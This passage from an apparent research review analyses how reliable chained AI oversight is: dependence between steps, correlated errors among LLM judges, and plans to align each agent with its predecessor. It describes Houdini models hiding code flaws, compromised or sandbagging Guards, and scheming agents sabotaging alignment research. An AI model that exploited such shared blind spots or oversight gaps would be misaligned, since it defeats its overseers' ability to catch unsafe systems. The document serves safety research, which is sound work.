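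The results also measure degrees of improvement, such as one chess model solving 48.2% of puzzles where another solves 44.1%, whereas a step in an oversight chain either holds or fails. Judged as pass or fail, the whole filtered chess chain is a single trial. It shows that useful knowledge can survive several handovers, but it gives no estimate of how often a chain would let a dangerous system through.

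Researchers could test the 2025 formula directly by linking the games that Engels and colleagues played separately. In Backdoor Code, for example, each model that had tried to hide a flaw would next review a stronger model's program, with its earlier attempt and the verdict still in its context. Researchers could compare the share of chains in which every Guard won with the product of the separate win rates. If about 10% of chains succeeded, as the formula predicts for that game across 400 points, measuring that share to within 2 percentage points would take nearly 900 complete chains.

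## What happens to the estimate when steps are not independent

No published study appears to have run the complete adversarial chains needed to test the multiplication rule directly, but probability theory can still show how far wrong the rule could be. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* warns that dependencies between real steps could "compound or attenuate errors", but does not work out when each would happen. Fewer runs of a chain fail than the rule predicts if failures tend to occur in the same runs, and more fail if the early steps leave later Guards weaker than the ones researchers tested.

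### The exact rule

Multiplication always gives the right answer if every factor is the right one. With $S_j$ for the success of step $j$, the probability that all $n$ steps succeed is

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\,P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2)\cdots P(S_n \mid S_1, \ldots, S_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor after the first is the success rate of a step in the runs where every earlier step succeeded. Independence is the special case in which earlier successes don't affect later rates. A rate from a separate game can replace each factor only in that case.

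In the company's chain from A to D, the last factor is C's chance of catching D in runs where A caught B and B caught C. The games measure how often a fresh copy of C catches D, which may be a different number.

Li (2026) draws this distinction in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, for software that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the kind of attack. If engineers can cap each stage's failure rate in the cases where all earlier stages succeeded, they can multiply the resulting minimum success rates to get a valid minimum for the whole pipeline, but a cap on the failure rate across all cases does not justify this.

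Nothing that happens after the first failure affects the rule's result. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of long step-by-step reasoning by language models, found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Errors clearly lead to more errors, but only the first rate matters for a flawless run. If each step depended only on the one before, the chance of getting all 20 steps right would be 0.969²⁰, or 53%. Using the average error rate of about 3.3% instead would give 51%, which is slightly too low.

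### Limits that hold under any dependence

Suppose researchers know how often each step fails in the running chain, but not whether the failures coincide. With $f_j$ for the failure rate of step $j$, the chain's success rate must lie between two limits:

$$1 - \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j \;\le\; P(\text{all succeed}) \;\le\; 1 - \max_j f_j$$

The chain does worst when no two steps ever fail in the same run, because every failure then ruins a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is then one minus the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. If that sum is greater than one, the lower limit is zero. The chain does best when the other steps fail only in runs where the weakest step also fails, in which case it succeeds as often as the weakest step.

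For the worked example with a general gap of 1200 and a Guard's advantage at parity of 800, the limits are as follows.

| Steps | Failures never coincide | Independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 75.1% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 80.9% | 82.3% | 96.2% |
| 7 | 81.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 80.4% | 82.1% | 98.0% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 75.5% | 98.6% |

With seven steps, the estimate that assumes independence is 83%, barely above the worst case of 82% and far below the best case of 97%. In the worst case, failures never coincide. Rare independent failures seldom coincide either, so the two estimates are close. Seven is still the best number of steps if failures never coincide. If three steps each fail once in 30,000 attempts, the chain fails at most once in 10,000, however the failures are related.

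The limits are much wider when the steps are unreliable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that for four components with a success rate of 75% each, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Most of the 2025 estimates are in this range. If a chain of two equally hard steps has a calculated success rate of 10%, each step succeeds about 32% of the time, and the true rate for the chain could be anything from 0% to 32%.

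*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limits for labels made by AI. In its method, a model answers the simple parts of a harder problem, a rule combines the answers into a label for the whole problem, and the model trains on such labels before moving on to harder problems. If the combining rule is valid and errors never cancel out, the share of wrong labels is at least the error rate of the least accurate part and at most the sum of all the parts' error rates. With ten parts at 90% accuracy each, between 0% and 90% of the labels could be correct, compared with 35% if the errors were independent.

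In one of their experiments, the model learned to find routes through mazes made of several rooms. A starting model that solved 99.4% of single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds of training. One that solved 79.9% of single rooms reached only 19.4%. Accuracy on single rooms matters a great deal, as the limits suggest. However, the limits apply to the labels, while these figures measure what the model learned from them.

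Shin and colleagues also describe a failure in which every part is correct but the combined answer is wrong. To add 1160 and 2245, their rule splits the numbers into blocks, adds 11 to 22 and 60 to 45, and joins the results, 33 and 105. The rule doesn't carry the 1, so the label is 33105 instead of 3405. With such cases left in the training data, the final model averaged 33.5% on longer additions, compared with 93.7% when a filter removed them.

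An oversight chain could fail in a similar way. Each Guard might correctly find that the next system is almost as safe as itself, yet the small differences could add up and leave the final system unsafe. The worked example's minimum of 82% rests on the assumption that seven successful steps amount to successful oversight of the last system.

### When failures fall in the same runs

In 1,000 runs of the seven-step chain, each step fails about 26 times. If the failures are independent, about 169 runs contain at least one failure. If the steps all fail in the same 26 runs, the other 974 succeed, even though each step is no more reliable.

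A common cause could produce such clustering. For example, some attempts might involve a kind of software that every Guard finds hard to review. Li gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time, using a correlation of 0.298 from his experiments with the traffic software. At least one step fails in 9.8% of runs if the steps are independent, and in 8.3% if they are correlated.

If failures always coincide, adding steps always helps. The chain then succeeds as often as its weakest step, and every extra intermediate system narrows the gap at that step. In the worked example, success approaches 99% as the number of steps grows. The earlier finding that a chain can't help in an even game, where the Guard has no advantage, also depends on independence. With a general gap of 400 in such a game, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Ten steps all succeed 44% of the time if their failures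 always coincide, but only 0.03% of the time if the steps are independent.

Steps can also be negatively dependent, so that failure at one makes failure at another less likely. Consider a two-step chain across the gap of 1200, where developers can't place the intermediate system exactly. It is 200 points too high half the time and 200 points too low the other half. One step then covers 800 points and succeeds 50% of the time, while the other covers 400 and succeeds 91% of the time. The first and second steps each succeed 70% of the time on average, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 50% for the chain. The chain actually succeeds 45% of the time, because a shorter step always comes with a longer one. Any chain across a fixed total gap has some of this negative dependence if the spacing varies.

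Even when every pair of steps has positively correlated failures, a chain can succeed less often than it would if the steps were independent. Li constructs two cases with three steps, each of which fails half the time, and a correlation of 0.08 between every pair. In the first case, the chain succeeds in 27% of runs, two steps fail in 69%, and all three fail in 4%. In the second, the chain succeeds in 4% of runs, one step fails in 69%, and all three fail in 27%. With independent steps, the chain would succeed in 12.5% of runs.

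Li proves that clustering helps a chain under a stronger condition called association. Association means that if two quantities never decrease as more steps fail, they are not negatively correlated. The second case violates this condition.

Developers could narrow the limits by recording how often groups of steps succeed together. For a pipeline of four AI agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated the lowest overall success rate consistent with their measurements, allowing for sampling error. This minimum was 25% when they used the success rates of each agent and every pair, and 41% when they added those of every group of three.

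They advise against relying on a fitted model of the dependence between steps. In one of their examples, a standard model matches the success rate of every step and every pair of steps, but estimates the success rate of the whole chain at 39% when the true rate is 33%. More data of the same kind only makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Counting complete successful runs directly avoids the problem, if developers can do enough runs.

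### Why correlation hurts a panel of overseers

Developers might assign several overseers to one step and let the majority decide. Shared errors are harmful in this case. If three overseers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single overseer.

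Over five independent steps, the difference grows to 28 percentage points (87% against 59%). The next table also includes the case where the panels all fail in the same runs.

| Three overseers per step | Five steps fail independently | Five steps fail in the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors within each panel | 87% | 97% |
| Identical errors within each panel | 59% | 90% |

A developer would want the overseers in a panel to have different blind spots, but would want any failures at different steps to fall in the same runs. If a single cause makes every overseer at every step fail together, the chain succeeds 90% of the time, slightly more often than when all failures are independent. With two steps instead of five, the comparison reverses, because the chain would succeed 94% of the time with independent failures and still 90% with the common cause.

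In Li's example, two steps each have a 5% failure rate. Correlation between their failures makes the chain less likely to fail, but it also raises the probability that both steps fail from 0.25% to 1.67%, a factor of 6.7. That would be very bad for two overseers who serve as backups for each other.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated panels of three AI reviewers in which two votes decide. A fault in the observations the reviewers relied on raised the panel's failure rate on unsafe tasks from 0.4% to 99.6%, and a fault in a shared computation raised it from 0.2% to 82.2%. When the observation fault was present, two of the reviewers failed 93% and 96% of the time, and both failed in 88% of cases, close to the 89% expected if their failures were independent. The reviewers could therefore look independent in every test that kept the shared fault constant and still fail together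 when it appeared.

Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, uses a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent voters a panel is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of overseers and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, three overseers are worth 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth only about two. Ferreira found that real votes on open-ended questions were right more often than the formula predicts, because the wrong answers were scattered and the right answer could win with less than half the votes. Overseers who can only approve or reject have just one possible wrong answer, so a panel of them would not get this benefit.

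The Marquis de Condorcet's classic eighteenth-century argument for majority voting also assumes independent votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) lists several later attempts to extend it to dependent votes. None of this changes the rule for a chain, because later steps cannot outvote a failed step the way a panel can outvote one mistaken member.

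### Guards that are worse than the ones tested

So far, each step has kept its measured success rate and only the overlap between failures has changed, but in a real chain the rates could change too. Each Guard in the games is a fresh copy with honest instructions, whereas the Guard in a chain was the Houdini one step earlier. Developers may have caught its hidden flaw and retrained it, but the retraining might have left part of the flaw in place or made the system slightly worse at checking code. An imperfect overseer can also approve a system that holds back slightly when it reviews other systems, because that fault is harder to spot than outright sabotage.

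A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. It is an illustration, not a published estimate. Take the worked example and subtract 50 Elo points from the Guard's advantage after each step. The Guard's lead in domain Elo at step $j$ is then

$$b - \frac{D}{n} - 50\,(j-1)$$

The first Guard loses nothing, the second loses 50 points, and the seventh loses 300.

| Steps | Success with no loss | Success with 50 points lost after each step |
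|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 53.4% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 70.6% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 69.2% |
| 7 | 83.1% | 60.7% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The best number of steps falls from seven to four, and the best success rate falls from 83% to 71%. Developers who built seven steps because they didn't know about the loss would succeed only 61% of the time. Their last Guard would fail 13% of the time instead of 2.6%.

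The 82% minimum does not apply here because it holds only for failure rates in the running chain, and these developers measured theirs with fresh Guards. The loss also grows with the number of handovers rather than the distance covered, so it is worse for longer chains. Losing even 20 points per step would cut the best number of steps to five and the success rate to 78%.

A small risk of serious damage can lower the chain's chance of success about as much as the gradual loss of fifty points. If each of the six new Guards in a seven-step chain had a 5% chance of approving everything it saw, the chain would succeed 61% of the time. A developer who retrains a system after catching it would have to be very sure that the repair had worked to rule out a 5% risk.

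A system that has tried to hide a flaw and learned how its overseer found it might instead become better at finding such flaws in others. If every Guard gained 50 points over the one before, the seven-step chain would succeed 91% of the time. Researchers could test which effect is larger by having fresh and previously overseen copies of the same model review the same programs.

### Uncertainty that all the steps share

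The Guard's advantage at parity is an estimate, and an error in it affects every step. Suppose the best guess is 800 points, but the true value is equally likely to be 600 or 1000. With seven steps, the chain succeeds 57% of the time if the value is 600 and 94% if it is 1000. The average is 75%, lower than the 83% that the best guess gives, because the smaller advantage reduces the chance of success by 26 percentage points while the larger one raises it by only 11.

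Positive correlation still helps in this example, but not enough to offset the loss. Averaged over the two possible values, each step succeeds 95.7% of the time, and seven independent steps at that rate would all succeed 73% of the time. The true average is 75%, because most failures occur in the less favourable game. The uncertainty therefore seems to help when this 75% is compared with the product of the average step rates, but to hurt when it is compared with an estimate that ignores the uncertainty.

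The exact rule accounts for dependence between steps by using each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Each success makes the favourable value slightly more likely. Six successes in a row are only weak evidence that a chain has this value, raising its probability from 50% to 61%. The seventh step's chance of success is then 96.4%, compared with 95.7% for the first.

Li separates the average risk over many possible systems from the risk of the one a company deploys. A 75% success rate is a reasonable forecast before anyone knows the Guard's advantage, but no chain in this example has that rate. Further single-step tests could show developers which of the two games they are in before they rely on the chain.

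The distinction matters more when developers use chains repeatedly. Ten chains would all succeed 6% of the time if the unknown advantage were drawn afresh for each, but 28% of the time if the same value applied to all ten. In the 28% case, they nearly always succeed because the value is 1000. The half-life formula leaves out this uncertainty because it uses one known failure risk per chain.

The pieces of evidence about a single step can also share errors. A developer may combine many estimates of whether the next system will answer honestly, but if those estimates all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they are not independent reasons to trust the system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that existing oversight methods do not deal adequately with correlations between such estimates.

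### Repairing errors between steps

In the 2025 model, a chain fails as soon as one step fails, but engineers often build systems that can recover. John von Neumann showed that unreliable components can carry out reliable computations if majority votes correct the errors at regular intervals. Ferreira proposes a version for chains of language models. After every few steps, several models check the partial result in a restoring stage and correct it by majority vote before the next step begins. The number of extra model calls per step is roughly the number of checkers divided by the number of steps between checks.

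In the seven-step example, adding a restoring stage after each step that repaired 80% of failures would raise the chain's success rate from 83% to 96%. A single stage at the end that repaired 80% of failed chains would raise it to 97%. But that last stage would involve judging the most capable system, and several compromised Guards might already have done damage by then. Earlier repairs deal with weaker systems. Ferreira likewise recommends concentrating checks on the early stages of a chain, since later stages build on their results.

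A restoring stage can also make things worse by "correcting" sound results. For example, a stage that repairs every failure but spoils 3% of sound results would do more harm than good after a single step, when only 2.6% of results are bad. After three steps, about 7.6% are bad, and the same stage would cut this to 2.8%. Ferreira therefore requires the restoring stage's own error rate to be lower than the errors that have built up since the last repair.

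Ferreira has not yet tested restoring stages of this kind. In the closest experiment, 16 copies of a small model revised an arithmetic answer one after another. The final answer was right 50% of the time, compared with 52% for a majority vote using the same amount of compute, a difference well within the margin of error. Passing an answer along for revision does not necessarily remove its errors.

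An AI system is also harder to restore than a number in a computer. The checkers must recognise that a Guard has gone wrong, and developers need a sound version to return to. Developers could keep the last trusted version of every system and repeat all later steps whenever the checkers find a fault. This would help only if the checkers can find faults that the original overseer missed, because checkers with the same blind spots would approve the same bad systems.

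### Judges who read only other judges

One way to try to repair an unreliable overseer is to have a second judge oversee it, and a third oversee the second. Mason and Anand (March 2026) proved in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that the added judges provide no new information if each sees only the text passed on by the previous one.

The argument starts with a single judge who reads a model's answer but lacks the resources to verify it. Suppose a user asks what Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. But the judge may not be able to tell a plausible invented conclusion from a true one, so no reward based on the judge's verdict can teach the model to distinguish the two cases.

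If a second judge sees only what the first passes on, two situations that look identical to the first judge also look identical to the second. The same is true for any finite number of judges added this way. Cleverer judges don't help, because the text that reaches them lacks the information they need to tell the situations apart. The same reasoning underlies Xu's limit on safety monitors, which no monitor can beat when leaky and clean conversations look alike.

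The theorem doesn't cover a judge who goes back to the original evidence. Mason and Anand explicitly exclude arrangements in which one judge picks out suspicious answers and a second inspects them afresh. Extra signals from inside the model can also improve the choice of which answers to check. On 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, four models responded correctly 76% of the time on average. Checking the 20% of answers whose length looked most suspicious, and replacing any that were made up, raised this to 83%. Choosing the answers by the model's uncertainty about each word instead raised it to 87%.

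The judges in this stack all assess the same answer, and each sees no more of it than the one before. In a chain of overseers, by contrast, B examines C, and C then examines D, a new system with its own code and behaviour. Each step can therefore bring in new evidence, so the theorem doesn't limit how many steps can succeed.

The theorem does apply if developers use reports from the top of the chain to reassure themselves about decisions at the bottom. C's report on D contains no new evidence about whether A was right to trust B. To check that decision, someone has to examine B again.

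## How often AI models make the same mistakes

Suppose B reviews C's code, and neither system knows that a common way of storing passwords is unsafe. C uses it and B approves the code, so the flaw gets through without C having to hide anything. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, mostly by giving many models the same questions and comparing their errors.

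### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure is how often two models are both right or both wrong. But accurate models are usually right, so they match often even if their mistakes are unrelated. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and err independently, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they share half their mistakes, both are right on 85% and both are wrong on 5%, so they match on 90%. Shared mistakes are five times as common in the second case, but the share of questions on which the models match is only 8 percentage points higher.

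Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this, called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models match, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy. In the example, $k$ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In general, $k$ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that are always right and wrong together. When two models are equally accurate, $k$ equals the ordinary correlation between their errors.

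Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. To avoid this, Goel and colleagues devised a score called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It uses the same fraction but calculates both parts from the probabilities that the models give to each option. For questions with $m$ options,

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average of } \sum_{i} p_1(i)\,p_2(i) \qquad\qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

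where $p_1(i)$ and $p_2(i)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $i$, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are their average probabilities for the correct option. If both averages are 60% on four-option questions, independent models would agree 41% of the time. An observed agreement of 60% then gives a CAPA of 0.32.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler correction. Among the questions that two models both got wrong, it counts how often they gave the same wrong answer. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. This measure ignores how often both models err, and it is useless for overseers who can only approve or reject, because two wrong verdicts are then always the same. Most studies of AI judges therefore use the correlation between errors.

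### More capable models share more mistakes

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

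A common origin explains part of the agreement on wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. Agreement also rose with accuracy. The regression implies that if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement would be 5 points higher on the larger leaderboard and 13.5 points higher on the smaller one. A shared developer added only 2.2 points on the smaller leaderboard.

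Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions.

Among newer models, the more accurate ones also appear to have more correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Five small open-weight models (which anyone can download) were right 66% of the time on the same pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

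The difficulty of some questions seems to explain only a small part of why models make the same mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation among the strongest judges hardly changed on this dataset. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on items that 100 people had also labelled. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 22 percentage points less often than it would have been with independent errors, and differences in difficulty accounted for only 7% of that gap. A finer adjustment for difficulty raised this share to 13.5%, and to as much as a third on other datasets.

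### Judges accept the mistakes of similar models

Goel and colleagues also tested how models check answers, by having nine AI judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation for individual judges was between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

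*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they checked. Checking helped most when the two models came from different families and least when a model checked itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that every checker was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though it was not told the source. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how easy each model's errors were to accept.

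Similarity also matters for weak-to-strong training. In 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that the stronger model gained more from the weaker one's labels on tasks where the two made different mistakes. This may help explain why Burns and colleagues saw gains that varied so much between tasks.

### Forecasts and fixed claims

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

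The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The outcome is the same for every model, so their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated. If two programs picked forecasts at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, the correlation between their errors would be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. A clearer sign of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

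Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a case closer to oversight, in which two models both accept a false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. They took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones by the model's internal activity. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for one type of probe, a difference that could be due to chance.

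If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With the probes, each term accounted for roughly half of the shared mistakes.

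### Why the figures differ

The correlation between models' errors depends heavily on the task and on how it is measured. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested up to 67 models and found an average correlation of 0.53 on mathematics, 0.27 on programming and 0.25 on multiple-choice science. Another standard formula gave 0.78 on the same mathematics data. It estimates the correlation between hidden continuous scores that could underlie the right and wrong answers.

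The format of the questions also affects how often models fail together. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When the models had to answer 79 of these questions without seeing the options, every model failed on the same 10. A weak model can sometimes guess correctly from a list of options, which makes it less likely that all the models fail on the same question. Approving or rejecting a system is also a choice from a short list, so lucky guesses could make overseers look more independent than they are.

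| Study | Task | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Exam questions, two leaderboards | Same wrong answer when both err | 60% and 42% |
| Spiro | Forecasts | Correlation of forecast minus outcome | 0.77 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better answer, three strongest judges | Correlation of errors | 0.56 |
| Chen | Mathematics | Correlation of errors | 0.53 |
| Kohli | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Correlation of errors | 0.39 |
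| Gorbett and colleagues | Accepting false claims | Correlation of errors | 0.25 (answers), 0.28 (probes) |

The models also differ in age and strength. Spiro used models from 2024, Gorbett and colleagues used only open-weight models, and Hossain and colleagues included some of the strongest models of 2026. The best evidence that capability matters comes from comparisons within one study, such as the 0.56 and 0.20 that Hossain and colleagues measured on the same pairs of answers. A developer could not assume that any of these averages is the correlation for a particular Guard and Houdini.

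### What a shared blind spot does to one step

When an overseer shares a blind spot with the system it oversees, that step is less likely to succeed. The formula for false claims gives a sense of the size. If both systems have the same error rate $p$, the chance that the overseer accepts a mistake the other system has made is

$$p + \rho\,(1-p)$$

If an overseer and the system it checks each have an error rate of 10%, the overseer misses 10% of the system's mistakes when their errors are independent, 33% when the correlation between their errors is 0.25, and 60% when it is 0.56. Three such steps, independent of one another, would all catch the mistake 73%, 31% and 6% of the time, respectively. These figures are illustrative, because they treat the overseer's verdict as its own answer to the same question and cover only unintentional mistakes.

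A Houdini that plants a flaw on purpose knows about it, so it has no blind spot there. But if the Houdini resembles its Guard, it could look for flaws that it would have missed itself. The studies of shared error did not test this.

The 2025 games include some of the effect, because the Guards faced actual Houdinis and any shared weakness lowered the Guards' win rates, but the fitted ratings average it out. Engels and colleagues could use their existing data to check how much this matters. Their 196 pairings include each model against itself and against others from the same company, so they could test whether Guards win these games less often than the ratings predict.

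A chain deliberately places systems of similar ability next to each other, and such systems share more mistakes. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a strong judge and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.42 for two strong judges from different companies. Wider gaps in ability would still expose few extra errors and add many false alarms, because small judges make more mistakes of their own. The strong judges were wrong 11% of the time and the small ones 34%. From these averages, a small judge would disagree with about 57% of a strong judge's mistakes, while another strong judge would disagree with 52%. About five in six of the small judge's disagreements would be its own mistakes, compared with half for the other strong judge.

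### Whether steps fail together

The independence assumption is about whether A's failure to catch B makes B's failure to catch C more or less likely. The correlation between models answering the same question can't settle this, because the two checks are of different pieces of work. Correlation can also have the opposite effect in a chain, since failures that cluster in the same runs can raise its chance of success.

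Shared mistakes might cause failures to cluster. If a chain worked only with material like the 51 items that all of Kohli's judges got wrong, every Guard might fail in the same run. But nobody has measured how often all of a chain's material would be this hard, or what happens when a system that has just been overseen becomes the next overseer.

Linking the 2025 games into chains would show the effects of the material and the handovers together. To separate them, researchers would also need to have fresh copies of the models play every step on the same closely matched tasks, such as programs of the same type. Any clustering among the fresh copies would come from the material, and any further difference in the linked chains would come from the handovers.

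Correlations between pairs of steps do not determine how often the whole chain succeeds, so measuring that would require recording the result of every step in each complete run. Estimates from pairs can be far off. In Chen's mathematics data, a standard statistical model fitted to every pair of AI models predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of questions, but they all failed on 5.2% (17 of 330).

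### How much different model families help

Choosing an overseer from a different model family may reduce shared blind spots, though family matters in some studies and hardly at all in others. Family made a clear difference for the 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labelled products for online shops, and for the image-reading models in *Hidden Clones* (2026).

| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
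|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen (mixed questions) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues (strongest judges) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues (one type of probe) | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Models with a lower correlation can still share about as many mistakes. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

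Lu and colleagues saw a clearer benefit from using a checker from a different model family, perhaps because their checkers read another model's full solution and could be persuaded by reasoning like their own. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. An overseer in a chain judges another model's output, so the results of Lu and colleagues are probably the better guide.

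Developers can also measure directly how much the models' errors overlap. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), choosing a second judge from another model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the first. Replacing the first judge's verdict with the second's helped most (by 10 percentage points) in the arrangement where the judges' error consistency was lowest (0.34), and least (by 3 points) where their error consistency was highest (0.65). This pattern comes from only six arrangements, so it is worth testing further but is not yet established.

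A different model may also help just because it is better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in documents and code written by one model. One review by the original model and one by a different model together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 43%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain might have come from that model's ability.

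### Reading internal activity and checking for contradictions

Probes reduced shared mistakes more than a change of family did. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for the models' tendency to answer "yes", both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when answering, while both probes in a pair accepted 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the overlap due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled claims, which would be scarce near the top of a chain.

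Asking judges to reason step by step did not make them more independent. In Kohli's tests, it raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. An overseer judges a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. With the same adjustment for "yes" answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes, depending on the dataset. In most of the rest, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which can't be distinguished from a correct verdict without an answer key.

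## Plans to align each AI with the help of the last

Near the top of a real chain, developers will have no known correct answers to check against, so they will have to judge from indirect evidence whether each new system is safe enough to help with the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, examines one plan for doing this. In this plan, a company uses many copies of one AI system, Agent N, to research how to align its successor, Agent N+1. People and agents together produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

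The chain starts with Agent 0, which people have to check without help from an earlier agent. At first the agents write code, run experiments and look for bad behaviour, while people choose the questions and decide what the results mean. Later the agents propose research directions and put together much of the assessment. People then act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

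A step in this plan can go wrong in three ways. A scheming Agent N may sabotage the research. The agents and people may find no way to align Agent N+1, in which case they know it and can end the chain without deploying an unsafe system. Or the assessment may look convincing but be wrong. The 2025 model has no equivalent of the second case. If Agent N+1 is going to do research, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2, which never comes up in the 2025 games.

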